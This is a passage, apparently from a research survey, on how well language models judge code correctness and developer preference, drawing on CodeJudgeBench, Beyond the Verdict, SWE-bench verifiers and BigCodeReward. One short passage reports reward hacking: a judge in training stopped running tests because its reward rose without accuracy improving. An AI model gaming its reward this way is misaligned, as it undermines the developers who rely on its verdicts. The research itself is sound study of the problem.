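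Selecting pairs this way lowers the scores of the judges used to select them, even if those pairs are no harder than the rest. Suppose five judges each independently have a 75% chance of being right on every pair, and a pair counts as "hard" if at most three of them get it right. About 37% of pairs would be hard, close to the 39% of generation pairs in CodeJudgeBench's hard split. The five judges would average only 53% on those pairs, while an equally able sixth judge that wasn't used in the selection would still average 75%.

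Real judges also share mistakes, which lowers the figure further. If the five always gave the same answers, all their errors would be in the hard split, and they would score about 32% on a split of the same size. A weak judge whose errors are mostly unrelated to theirs would lose much less accuracy on the hard split. AceCodeRM-7B fits this description, falling only from 60% on easy generation pairs to 51% on hard ones, while RM-R1-32B falls from 92% to 38%.

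Some of the difficulty carries over to judges outside the original study. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) ran two small Qwen models on the CodeJudgeBench pairs. Neither was among the 26 judges, so neither could have influenced the split between easy and hard pairs. Averaged over both orders, Qwen3-4B scored 92% on easy generation pairs and 46% on hard ones. The general-purpose Qwen judge gave a usable answer only about 44% of the time, and the scores are rough because they leave out the rest. Still, a new judge of 2025-era ability seems to make many of the same errors as the old ones. The overall scores are a safer basis for comparison because they don't depend on the split.

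### Order, scoring method and presentation

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the two responses changed accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B favoured the second response on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct program came first in generation pairs and second in repair pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed the least.

A study that always puts the correct answer in the same position can overstate or understate a weak judge's accuracy. On test generation, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, chose the correct test 62% of the time when it came first and 38% when it came second. Its average accuracy across the two orders was 50%, no better than guessing.

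Pointwise scoring avoids the order problem but produced ties on about half of the generation pairs. QwQ-32B got 46% of pairs right and 7% wrong, and tied on the other 47%. If ties get half credit, its accuracy is 69%, compared with 77% when it judges pairwise. For Qwen3-14B, the gap is less than four points. These models are usually right when they give two programs different scores. The distilled 32B version of R1 is an exception: it scored the wrong program higher on 31% of pairs and the right one higher on 21%.

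Paul and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that reason in text and then write a score for a single program. One such model with 14 billion parameters reached 57% on functional correctness, while their own reward model of the same size reached 93%. They attribute the weakness partly to written scores having low resolution.

A judge's score on a pairwise benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it will rate single answers. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark of code completion, cites Gemini 2.5 Flash's 74.7% on CodeJudgeBench as one reason for choosing it as the judge, but then has it rate single completions from 0 to 5 for relevance and helpfulness. A separate check against 450 completions that people had scored is more useful evidence. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the human average and differed greatly from it in 11% of cases.

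Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. Twelve judges averaged 79% on code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69% on code from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65% on code from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs from a better coding model are harder to judge because the model solves the easy problems every time, which leaves no incorrect code to compare, and the mistakes it still makes are less obvious. More than half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs are in the hard split, compared with 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

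That doesn't explain everything, because the ranking of the judges also changes. RM-R1-32B trails Qwen3-8B by eight points on Claude's code but leads it by two on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Jiang and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that style or formatting affects judges' choices, as well as correctness. But the Gemini set has only 256 pairs, so a two-point lead could easily be chance.

The last of these experiments varied how much of the response the judge was given. Averaged over the same twelve judges, accuracy was 71.4% with the full response, including any explanation around the code, 70.3% with the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed. An explanation can reveal a mistake. If response A in the k-th largest example included the explanation "sort the list and take the k-th item", a judge could detect from it that the step for duplicates is missing. But the effect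 is small, and it was reversed for the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 80.6% with full responses and 82.0% with code alone.

### Picking one program out of several

A judge that is right on 82% of pairs may still be unreliable at picking the best of five programs. Jiang and colleagues' best-of-5 test counts a success only if a correct program beats every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 82% of the problems when the solutions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on 42% when they were its own. Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, at 44%.

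Most of the difficulty comes from the number of comparisons a correct program has to win. If a judge is right on each pair with probability p, and the comparisons are independent, a correct program beats all k incorrect ones with probability p^k.

| Accuracy on one pair (p) | 1 incorrect rival | 2 rivals | 4 rivals | 9 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 24% | 4% |
| 82% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 17% |
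| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 63% |

To succeed nine times in ten against four rivals, a judge would need a pairwise accuracy of 97.4%.

The independence assumption usually makes the estimated success rate too low. Suppose four of the five solutions to the k-th largest task all fail to handle duplicates, as response A does. A judge will probably detect the fault in all four or in none. If the four verdicts always agree, the success rate at p = 82% is 82% rather than 45%. Even when the faults differ, all four comparisons include the same correct program, so a judge that wrongly finds an error in that program may reject it every time.

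Uneven difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose a judge is always right on half of the problems and has p = 64% on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 82%, but it ranks a correct program above four incorrect ones 58% of the time, because it never fails on the easy half.

A reward model uses the same score for the correct program in every comparison, so that program's wins are linked. A reward model that scores at random ranks the correct program first among five 20% of the time. A pairwise judge that chooses at random in each comparison prefers the correct program to all four others only 6% of the time, though both have a pairwise accuracy of 50%.

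Actual success rates can also fall below the formula's predictions. Jiang and colleagues report how many problems had four, two to three, or one correct solution out of five. With those counts and Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairwise accuracy on each coding model, p^k predicts about 81% success on Claude's solutions, very close to the 82% observed, but about 56% on Gemini's own solutions, well above the 42% observed. Multiplying errors can't explain the gap, since most of these problems had only one incorrect solution. A possible cause is verdicts that change with the order of the two solutions. Averaged accuracy gives half credit for a flipped pair, but one bad verdict is enough for a correct solution to lose the selection. Jiang and colleagues attribute a similar shortfall in AceReason-Nemotron-14B to position bias. That model matches Qwen3-14B on single pairs but succeeds less often in best-of-5.

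The best-of-5 test is stricter than checking whether the chosen program works, so the 42% isn't the share of users who would receive working code. When four of five solutions are correct, a program picked at random works 80% of the time. By the same counts of correct solutions, random picks would solve about 63% of the Gemini problems.

A good pairwise score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful for selecting working code. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scores 87% on the correctness pairs in Paul and colleagues' benchmark. *Beyond the Verdict* tests a reward model from the same series, which reads code without running it, on solutions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote for LiveCodeBench problems. A random pick works 66.2% of the time. With eight solutions to choose from, the reward model's pick works 67.1% of the time, while a perfect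 choice would work 81.1% of the time. With 64 solutions, the reward model reaches 68.0%, and a perfect choice would reach 86.3%. On a harder set of problems with a larger Qwen model, the reward model does slightly worse than random.

Arbiter, the test-running judge from *Beyond the Verdict*, reaches 76.8% with eight solutions and 82.6% with 64. It uses far more computation per program than a reward model.

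### What models from 2026 can do

The version of CodeJudgeBench that Jiang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 still covers 26 judges. They added tests with renamed variables and misleading comments, and found that all the models were sensitive to such changes. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Beyond the Verdict*, in which judges decide whether a single program would be accepted in a programming contest.

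The USACO-Judge test set has 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. Human competitors and five language models wrote the programs, and a third are correct. A judge that rejects every program would score 66.7%, so accuracies on this test set aren't directly comparable with pairwise accuracies.

| Judge | Easier problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every program | 66.7% | 66.7% |
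| Qwen3.6-35B, reading only | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading only | 90.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, running code | 85.6% | 65.3% |
| Arbiter (Qwen3.6-35B after training), running code | 94.2% | 84.5% |

The best model on the harder problems scored 90.8%, again without running any code. Frontier models can now correctly judge most contest programs, including many written by strong coding models, by reading them. Smaller models can't do this reliably. Qwen3.6-35B did no better than a judge that rejects every program. Letting it run code helped mainly on the easier problems until it was also trained.

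Overall accuracy doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes. On the harder problems, 78% of the programs Arbiter accepted were correct, and it accepted 77% of all the correct programs. With an extra training penalty for accepting faulty code, 81% of the programs it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. The developers left the penalty out of the final model. Someone collecting examples of good code might prefer the version with the penalty, since missing a correct program matters little when there are plenty of others.

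### When the tests are wrong

All these scores assume that passing the tests means being correct. In a pair, the chosen program passed and the rejected one failed, but either result can mislead. Let f be the share of passing programs that are really wrong, and g the share of failing programs that are really right. If the two kinds of error are independent, there are four cases:

| Chosen program | Rejected program | Share of pairs | A perfect judge agrees with the label |
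|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | (1 − f)(1 − g) | always |
| wrong | wrong | f(1 − g) | half the time |
| right | right | (1 − f)g | half the time |
| wrong | right | fg | never |

In the middle two rows correctness doesn't favour either program, so a forced choice is a guess. Adding up the rows gives the highest score that a perfect judge of correctness could expect:

highest expected accuracy = 1 − (f + g) / 2

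At f = g = 4%, the limit on measured accuracy is 96%. Most of the 4-point loss comes from pairs in which both solutions are correct or both are incorrect, since the label is backwards on just 0.16% of pairs.

Having too few tests raises f. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated a false positive rate of 62% for its contest problems before tests were added and poorly covered problems removed, and 4% afterwards. If g were zero, the limit would be 69% at the first rate and 98% at the second. Even after the changes, the tests accepted many programs that were correct but too slow. Adding more tests keeps exposing more faults. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, every model's score fell as the number of test cases grew. *CodeHacker* (2026) describes a system that generates tests to break specific programs, and these tests rejected wrong solutions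 that existing datasets had accepted.

Faulty grading raises g. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that on 35 of 122 contest problems, some of the solutions listed as correct failed the tests. Some of these problems allowed several answers, but the tests accepted only one.

LiveCodeBench, the source of CodeJudgeBench's labels, has had similar problems. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper on coordinating several calls to a model, documents two faults in its grading, one of which affects programs that read their input line by line with a common Python command. The grader's simulated input returned the first line every time, so a correct program could fail. Of 5,425 programs written by recent models for 100 hard problems, 371 used the command, and the grader failed 86% of those, compared with 18% of the others. If the 371 would otherwise have failed at 18% too, about a fifth of all the failures were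 correct programs. With g = 20%, the limit for a perfect judge would fall to 90%.

The effect on CodeJudgeBench could be much smaller, because it depends on coding style. Claude Fable 5 never used the command, and a separate group of five models used it in only one of 4,764 programs.

The other fault is that the grader accepts only one stored answer even when the problem allows several. This applied to four of the 100 problems, and LiveCodeBench's maintainers list eleven more. CodeJudgeBench's test-generation labels also come from direct comparison with a stored output, so a valid alternative answer would count as a bad test.

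Mislabelled pairs are likely to collect in the "hard" split, since good judges will disagree with a wrong label, or with each other when both programs work. If 5% of generation pairs were mislabelled and all of them landed in the hard split, they would make up 13% of it. A 5% rate of label errors can't explain most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18% error rate on the generation task, but it would matter a good deal for a judge scoring 95%.

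Strong judges can find some of the faults that tests miss. *Beyond the Verdict* includes 1,046 programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Claude Opus 4.8 called 76% of these programs faulty and produced a valid input that broke 67%. Qwen3.6-35B called more of them faulty (88%) from reading the code alone, but it found a breaking input for only 11%.

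## Why code is hard to judge without running it

Three reasons to expect judging code to be easier than writing it hold for some programs, but all three are weaker when the judge can only read the code. The first is that a judge only has to compare two finished programs, while a writer has to produce a whole one. The second is that one input that breaks a program is enough to prove it wrong. The third is that a model that can solve the task should be able to check someone else's attempt against the same requirements.

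### Comparing two programs

Comparison helps when the two programs are nearly identical. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges built on GPT-4-class models pick the right program in more than 97% of RewardBench's HumanEval pairs, where the wrong program is a copy with a small bug added. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used Python programs from the same source but showed them one at a time and asked whether each met its written requirement. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs and accepted 2% of the buggy ones, so it was right about 86% of the time. Part of the gap may come from differences in the prompts, but a judge that sees both versions can check just the characters that differ.

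A judge has no such shortcut when two programs were written separately. Responses A and B in the k-th largest example differ in their names, comments, layout and length, but the only difference that matters is that B calls `set` and A doesn't. To pick out that difference, a judge first has to work out that duplicates affect the answer, which is most of what it takes to solve the task.

### What a reader has to simulate

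To see A fail, a reader has to choose an input, follow the code and work out the right answer separately. This is the trace for [5, 5, 3] with k = 2:

| Step | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | no such step | {5, 3} |
| Sort, largest first | [5, 5, 3] | [5, 3] |
| Are there enough values? | yes, 3 | yes, 2 |
| Take position k − 1 = 1, counting from zero | 5 | 3 |
| Right answer according to the task | 3 | 3 |

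The last row comes from the task, because neither program contains it. Without that row, the trace shows only that A and B disagree.

Most inputs would not have exposed the fault, because A goes wrong only when the k largest items include a repeat. On [5, 3, 3] with k = 2, both programs correctly return 3 despite the duplicate. If someone tested A on lists of ten random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, with k = 3, only about one list in a hundred would break it. A breaking input is easy to write, but a reader has no reason to try one unless they already suspect duplicates.

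### One input can reject a program but not approve it

Showing that a program is correct requires an argument that covers every input. For B, the argument is short: a set keeps each value once, and sorting puts those values in order, so position k − 1 holds the k-th largest distinct value whenever there are enough of them. For a longer program, finding the argument can be harder than writing the code, because a programmer can write correct code without proving it correct. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no procedure can determine correctness for every possible program.

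This asymmetry affects how developers train judges. In *Beyond the Verdict*, 85% of the training programs for the Arbiter judge were faulty. In a trial run that rewarded only correct verdicts, the model largely stopped testing, going from 4.9 tool calls per program to fewer than one. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The developers then cut the reward for a correct rejection to 0.05 out of 1 unless the model also supplied evidence, with 0.75 for an input that really broke the program. A correct approval still earned the full reward, because no input could prove the program correct. The model could still gain by guessing that a program was correct.

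Finding a failing input is also a separate skill from suspecting that one exists. When the models could only read the code, Qwen3.6-35B found a valid failing input for 16% of all the faulty programs in those tests, and the best frontier model found one for 82%. The premise about failing inputs therefore holds fairly well for the strongest models, at least on contest problems.

### Rejecting code that is correct

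A judge that looks hard for faults can also report ones that aren't there. Jin and Chen measured this with three prompts on more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. In one prompt they asked only for a yes or no, in another they also asked for an explanation, and in the longest they asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

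| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, longest prompt | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted none of the buggy HumanEval programs, but it rejected 120 of the 164 correct ones, up from 43. Its overall accuracy fell from about 86% to 63%. Adding only a request for an explanation raised GPT-4o's rejection rate on HumanEval to 58.5% but lowered Mistral's to 31.1%.

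These results don't show that reasoning makes judges worse. All three prompts required the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't inform the verdict. Thinking models, which reason before answering, did best in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the wrongful rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48%, the model claimed a fault in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would show it. In 14%, it relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. In 13%, it claimed an error in a boundary case that the code handled correctly, and in 12%, it misread the task.

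A judge can easily add a requirement that the task doesn't state. In the k-th largest task, if k is 0, B looks up position −1, which in Python means the last item, so it returns the smallest value in the list. A judge could call that a bug, but the task doesn't define the "0-th largest" value. Some of the rejections may be arguable for the same reason, especially on MBPP, where the tasks are often a single sentence.

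### Does a good solver make a good judge?

The HumanEval results suggest that being able to solve a problem isn't enough to judge solutions to it reliably. Models of GPT-4o's generation solve most HumanEval problems, yet GPT-4o rejected a quarter of the correct solutions even with the shortest prompt.

Evidence from mathematics is more encouraging. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to hard problems step by step, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low standard, however, because a model that approved every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as it had written correctly.

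Judges that read code without running it are less accurate on harder problems. On the USA Computing Olympiad programs from *Beyond the Verdict*, GLM-5.2's accuracy fell from 94% on the two easier divisions to 81% on the harder ones, and Kimi-K2.5's fell from 83% to 73%. This fits the idea that judges are better at assessing solutions to problems they can solve, but harder problems may also have longer programs that are more difficult to trace. The tests didn't record whether each judge could solve the problems.

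A model's knowledge of the task also helps less when the model tends to make the same mistakes as the program's writer. A model that overlooks duplicates when it writes the k-th largest function will probably overlook them when it reads A. Splitting the judgement into smaller steps doesn't necessarily fix this. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested two small Qwen models on CodeJudgeBench pairs in a system called MARCH. In MARCH, one agent assesses a program, another splits that assessment into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the original reasoning. The program with more of its claims upheld wins. MARCH picked the correct program in 20.7% of pairs, while the same models asked directly picked it in 73.4%.

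Most of the loss came from ties. In about three-quarters of comparisons, MARCH generated the same questions for both programs. For example, the answer to "Does it return None when the list is too short?" is yes for both A and B on a short list without repeats, so the question can't distinguish them. The checker also marked 81% of the claims as correct, though it could check them only against the program itself. When Aly and colleagues withheld a verdict wherever the questions were identical, accuracy on the remaining half of the pairs rose to 36.9%, still far below a direct judge's.

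### Where the difficulty comes from

A very small edit can change whether code is correct. If B ended with `s[k]` instead of `s[k-1]`, it would return the wrong value for almost every list, and it would crash when k equalled the number of distinct values. The two versions would look nearly the same to a model that judges by general appearance.

Correct programs, on the other hand, can look nothing alike. This one also solves the k-th largest task:

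```python
def kth_largest(values, k):
    left = set(values)
    for _ in range(k - 1):
        left.discard(max(left, default=None))
    return max(left, default=None)
```

This program removes the largest value k − 1 times, without sorting, and returns the largest one left, or None if nothing remains. B looks much more like the faulty A than like this program, so a judge that used B as a model answer and looked for similar code could easily choose A.

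*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested judging patches, or proposed edits to a codebase, by similarity. A strong model wrote its own fix for each problem, and a judge ranked 16 candidate patches by how closely they resembled that fix. The top-ranked patch worked on 35.0% of problems, compared with 40.6% when the judge used a checklist of what a correct fix should do.

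The judge may also lack information that the writer had. A patch can look sensible and still break a function elsewhere that depends on the old behaviour. Even the original request may be missing. Paul and colleagues generated instructions from the code for some of the datasets they collected, because those datasets had none. A judge that scores such a pair relies on a reconstruction of what the programmer wanted.

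### How close the wrong program comes to being right

Strong models make subtler mistakes than weak ones, so it is hard to tell whether judges struggle with the strength of the writer or the subtlety of the mistake. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) introduces a benchmark that separates the two. Eight models wrote solutions to 4,903 contest problems in Python, C++ and Java, and every solution was run to find the share of tests it passes. The judge sees two to five programs by the same model and must pick the only one that passes every test. Random guessing is right 32.1% of the time.

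The wrong programs pass at most half of the tests in the easy lists and between 70% and 90% in the hard lists. The weaker writers are models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the stronger ones have 27 to 70 billion. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained code verifiers, which are judges specialised in correctness, only on easy lists from weaker writers, and tested them on other problems.

| Verifier | Weaker writers, easy lists | Stronger writers, easy lists | Weaker writers, hard lists |
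|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, long reasoning | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7B, long reasoning | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14B, long reasoning | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |
| 14B, short reasoning | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% |

The best verifier scores 4 points lower when the code comes from stronger models, and 21 points lower when the programs are nearly correct. A 14-billion-parameter model can therefore judge code by much larger models quite well, provided the mistakes are large. This suggests that the judges in Jiang and colleagues' study did worse on code from better models mainly because the mistakes were smaller. However, part of the 21-point drop may be because the verifiers weren't trained on nearly correct programs.

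Venkatkrishna and colleagues then removed parts of the training method to see which ones mattered:

- **Long reasoning** helped more as the verifier grew. Averaged over all the test sets, including one with misleading edits, a long reasoning budget was worth 9 points over short reasoning at 1.5 billion parameters, 15 at 7 billion and 26 at 14 billion.
- **Practice on fresh answers**, where the verifier learns from verdicts it has just produced instead of a fixed collection, helped less as the verifier grew. Going without it cost 23 points at the smallest size and 7 at the largest. On the hard lists it made no real difference to the 14B verifier, and training on a fixed collection cost about a fifth as much.
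- **Learning from wrong verdicts** as well as right ones was worth about 13 points on average at every size, but less than 2 points for the 14B verifier on the hard lists.

For nearly correct programs, long reasoning mattered most, which makes sense if the verifier has to trace the code to find the fault.

The verifiers also did well at selecting programs that a user might receive. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. A random pick worked 15.6% of the time, and a perfect choice would have worked 26.2% of the time. The best of the 21 verifiers reached 24.8% without running any code, which is 87% of the possible gain over a random pick. The 7-billion-parameter model was weak, however, and produced no correct solution for nearly three-quarters of the problems.

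### Letting the judge run the code

A judge can write an input, run both programs and compare the results instead of relying on reading alone. For the example pair, this removes the need to trace the sort or count positions from zero.

Findeis and colleagues gave judges a tool that runs code and tested them on 310 difficult contest problems, each with a correct reference solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without the tool, the judges chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. With it, one of the stronger setups rose from 38% to 72%, and GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 71%. Scores below 50% suggest that the judges preferred GPT-4's style, so some of the gain probably came from overcoming that preference. On the simple HumanEval pairs, where the judges were already nearly perfect, the tool lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The extra steps had few mistakes to correct there and could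 introduce new ones.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, running code did little to improve Qwen3.6-35B's verdicts on the harder Olympiad problems until the model was also trained. Running code helped more with finding inputs that make faulty programs fail. Across all the test sets, the share of faulty programs for which the model found such an input rose from 16% to 41% when it could run code, and to 63% after training.

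Running code can also give false confidence. On faulty programs that an online judge's standard tests had missed, the untrained model found a breaking input for 31% when it could run code, up from 11% when it couldn't. But it labeled only 67% of the programs faulty, down from 88%. A likely reason is that the model treated a failed search for a breaking input as a sign that the program was correct. Training raised the share of programs it broke to 51% and the share it labeled faulty to 83%.

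Running a program shows what it returns, but the judge still has to know what it should return. For contest problems, the judge can often check this by writing a slow program that tries every possibility, running it on small inputs and comparing the answers. Such a program may be easy to write even when an efficient solution is not, in which case judging is easier than solving. This doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the task. If the judge overlooks duplicates, for example, the slow program's answers will match A's.

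A judge that can find faults may help a stronger model write code. Arbiter has 35 billion parameters, but its feedback raised the expected score of the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics to 385 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 361. With only the official verdicts and scores as feedback, and the same limit on submissions, GPT-OSS reached 335. The official results are more reliable than Arbiter's verdicts but don't include an explanation of what went wrong.

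### Choosing between patches to real projects

Outside programming contests, running the code means installing a whole project, and its output can rarely be checked against a slow program that tries every possibility. Most studies of this setting use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real GitHub issues. An agent writes several patches for each issue, and a verifier picks one. The patch counts as working if it passes the project's own tests, which the verifier can't see. Test-based verifiers run tests that a model has written for the issue, while execution-free verifiers read only the patch and sometimes the agent's log.

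| Study and coding model | Patches per issue | Single attempt | Test-based | Execution-free | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| *SWE-RM*, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% | not given |
| *SWE-RM*, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% | not given |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 33.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
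| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 65.6% |

In the earliest of these studies, *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025), the two approaches were about equal. In the later ones, the execution-free verifiers lead by 5 to 7 points. The test-based verifiers fall short because models write poor tests. Choosing patches with the project's own tests would be perfect by definition, so the lead doesn't mean that reading a patch is more informative than running it.

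Jain and colleagues found that, for most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and many failed even on the correct patch. For a small number of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

Execution-free verifiers also have weaknesses, though some do see execution results. The verifier built by Jain and colleagues reads the agent's whole log, which includes the results of commands the agent ran. When they removed the log and left only the patch, the verifier's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. But the log also contains the agent's own optimistic comments. In one case, the verifier approved a wrong patch while giving most weight to passages where the agent said its fix worked.

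Raghavendra and colleagues therefore withheld the log from every verifier they compared. In their best method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explores the project and writes a checklist, giving each item a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the patch and marks each item as met or not, and the score is the weighted share of items met. This method beat a judge given only the issue and the patch by 3.5 points for one coding model and 4.0 for the other, which roughly indicates how much knowledge of the project helps. It still needs a working copy of the project to prepare the checklist, but not to score each patch.

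Another approach is to predict the test results. The verifier in *SWE-World* (2026) writes a predicted test report for each patch, then uses the report to judge the patch. With eight patches to choose from, it raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two older execution-free verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

Jain and colleagues got better results by combining an execution-free model, which reads patches, with generated tests than by using either alone. Their combined verifier keeps only the patches the model ranks highest, orders them by how many tests they pass, and breaks ties with the model's score. It reached 51.0%, closing more than half of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection, while each method alone closed less than a third. The model removes some of the wrong patches that a toxic test would have favoured, and the tests correct some of the model's mistakes.

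The same holds when the verdicts train a model. In *SWE-RM*, an agent trained on test results alone solved 51.8% of the tasks, and one trained on test results plus the reward model's score solved 54.8%. Training on the reward model's score alone gave faster progress at first but weaker results later. Two early reward models improved patch selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with one and collapsed with the other. The one that failed was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores were a poor guide to how likely an attempt was to be correct.

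Even good tests can miss problems in a patch. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the project's tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. GPT-5 classed 54% of the checklist's objections to these patches as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case, and 46% as redundant, too specific or mistaken. GPT-5 had also scored the patches, so this isn't an independent check.

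Tests also tend to use only well-formed inputs, so they can miss code that violates its contract with the programs that call it, as Paul and colleagues point out. Running A and B with k = 0 shows that both return the smallest value in the list. Whether that is a bug depends on the behavior the contract specifies, which running the programs cannot reveal.

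## Predicting which code developers prefer

A judge predicts preferences well if it picks the response that a person picked. This differs from identifying correct code, because a developer may prefer one of two programs that both work. In one case from Mittal and colleagues, a programmer was writing a method that counts, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. One suggested completion set the first day's answer explicitly and started the loop on the second day. The other was plainer and handled every day inside the loop. Eight judges gave the same verdict whichever completion came first, and five of them preferred the plainer one, but the programmer chose the other.

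A developer's choice between two pieces of code can depend on what they plan to do next, how the rest of the file is written, and taste. The judge sees at most part of that. Developers can also choose carelessly. A low score for predicting their choices could therefore result from how the developers chose as well as from the judge's errors.

### Votes from people who could run both programs

Zhuo and colleagues built the BigCodeReward benchmark in October 2025 from the 4,731 votes on their website. The judge reads all of a user's requests in a conversation and the final program from each of the two models, then answers A, B or tie. Votes for "both bad" count as ties, so random guessing scores a third. Each judge compared every pair of programs twice, once seeing only the code and once also seeing the results of running it, such as text output, error messages or a screenshot.

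| Judge | Code only | Code and output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% | +6.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% | +4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | +9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% | +5.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0% | 55.2% | +2.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | −10.5 |

These are seven of the 15 judges. Claude Sonnet 4 is slightly worse at predicting votes than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it beat that model by 21 points at picking correct code in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

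The judge's prompt may be part of the reason, because it says the most important factor is whether a program implements every requested feature completely and accurately. The users had no such instruction. One of them first asked for an event planner and checked that the form accepted a date, a time and a name. In the next message, the user complained that the interface looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours. A judge that followed its prompt strictly would check that the emojis were there but give little weight to how cheerful the page looked.

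Both InternVL3 models got worse at predicting preferences when they were also given the code's output. In two of the examples Zhuo and colleagues print, the smaller model picked the user's choice from the code alone but chose a tie when the output was added.

### Where seeing the output helps

The benefit of seeing the output varies a lot by task. The last column shows the average gain across the 13 judges other than the InternVL3 models.

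| Task | Share of prompts | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, code only | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with output | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 36.1% | 61.6% | 65.8% | 3.4 |
| Problem solving | 22.8% | 52.2% | 63.1% | 6.8 |
| Games | 16.0% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 5.4 |
| Scientific computing | 13.9% | 57.4% | 63.7% | 6.9 |
| Creative coding | 8.0% | 67.1% | 71.6% | 2.9 |
| Diagrams | 3.1% | 56.4% | 76.5% | 13.7 |

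By these averages, diagrams gained the most, and problem solving gained more than games. Zhuo and colleagues agree about diagrams but write that games gained more than problem solving. The diagram figures come from only about 150 votes, though nearly every judge improved by a wide margin.

Diagrams probably gain most because a picture of a diagram shows almost everything the user saw. The source code is a list of boxes and arrows, and it is hard to tell from the list whether the drawing will be legible. For web pages and games, the judges got only a screenshot of the opening state. In the sessions the website recorded, people trying a game pressed 21 keys and clicked five times on average. The screenshot doesn't show whether the arrow keys work, the game freezes at the second level, or a "submit" button does anything.

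In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge does better if an AI agent uses the program first. They collected 6,858 pairs of websites from Code Arena, another site where users vote between two models whose names are hidden. They removed ties and kept only votes by users who spent between one and ten minutes with the two websites. An agent took 30 actions on each website, such as clicking and typing, and the judge received a record of what happened.

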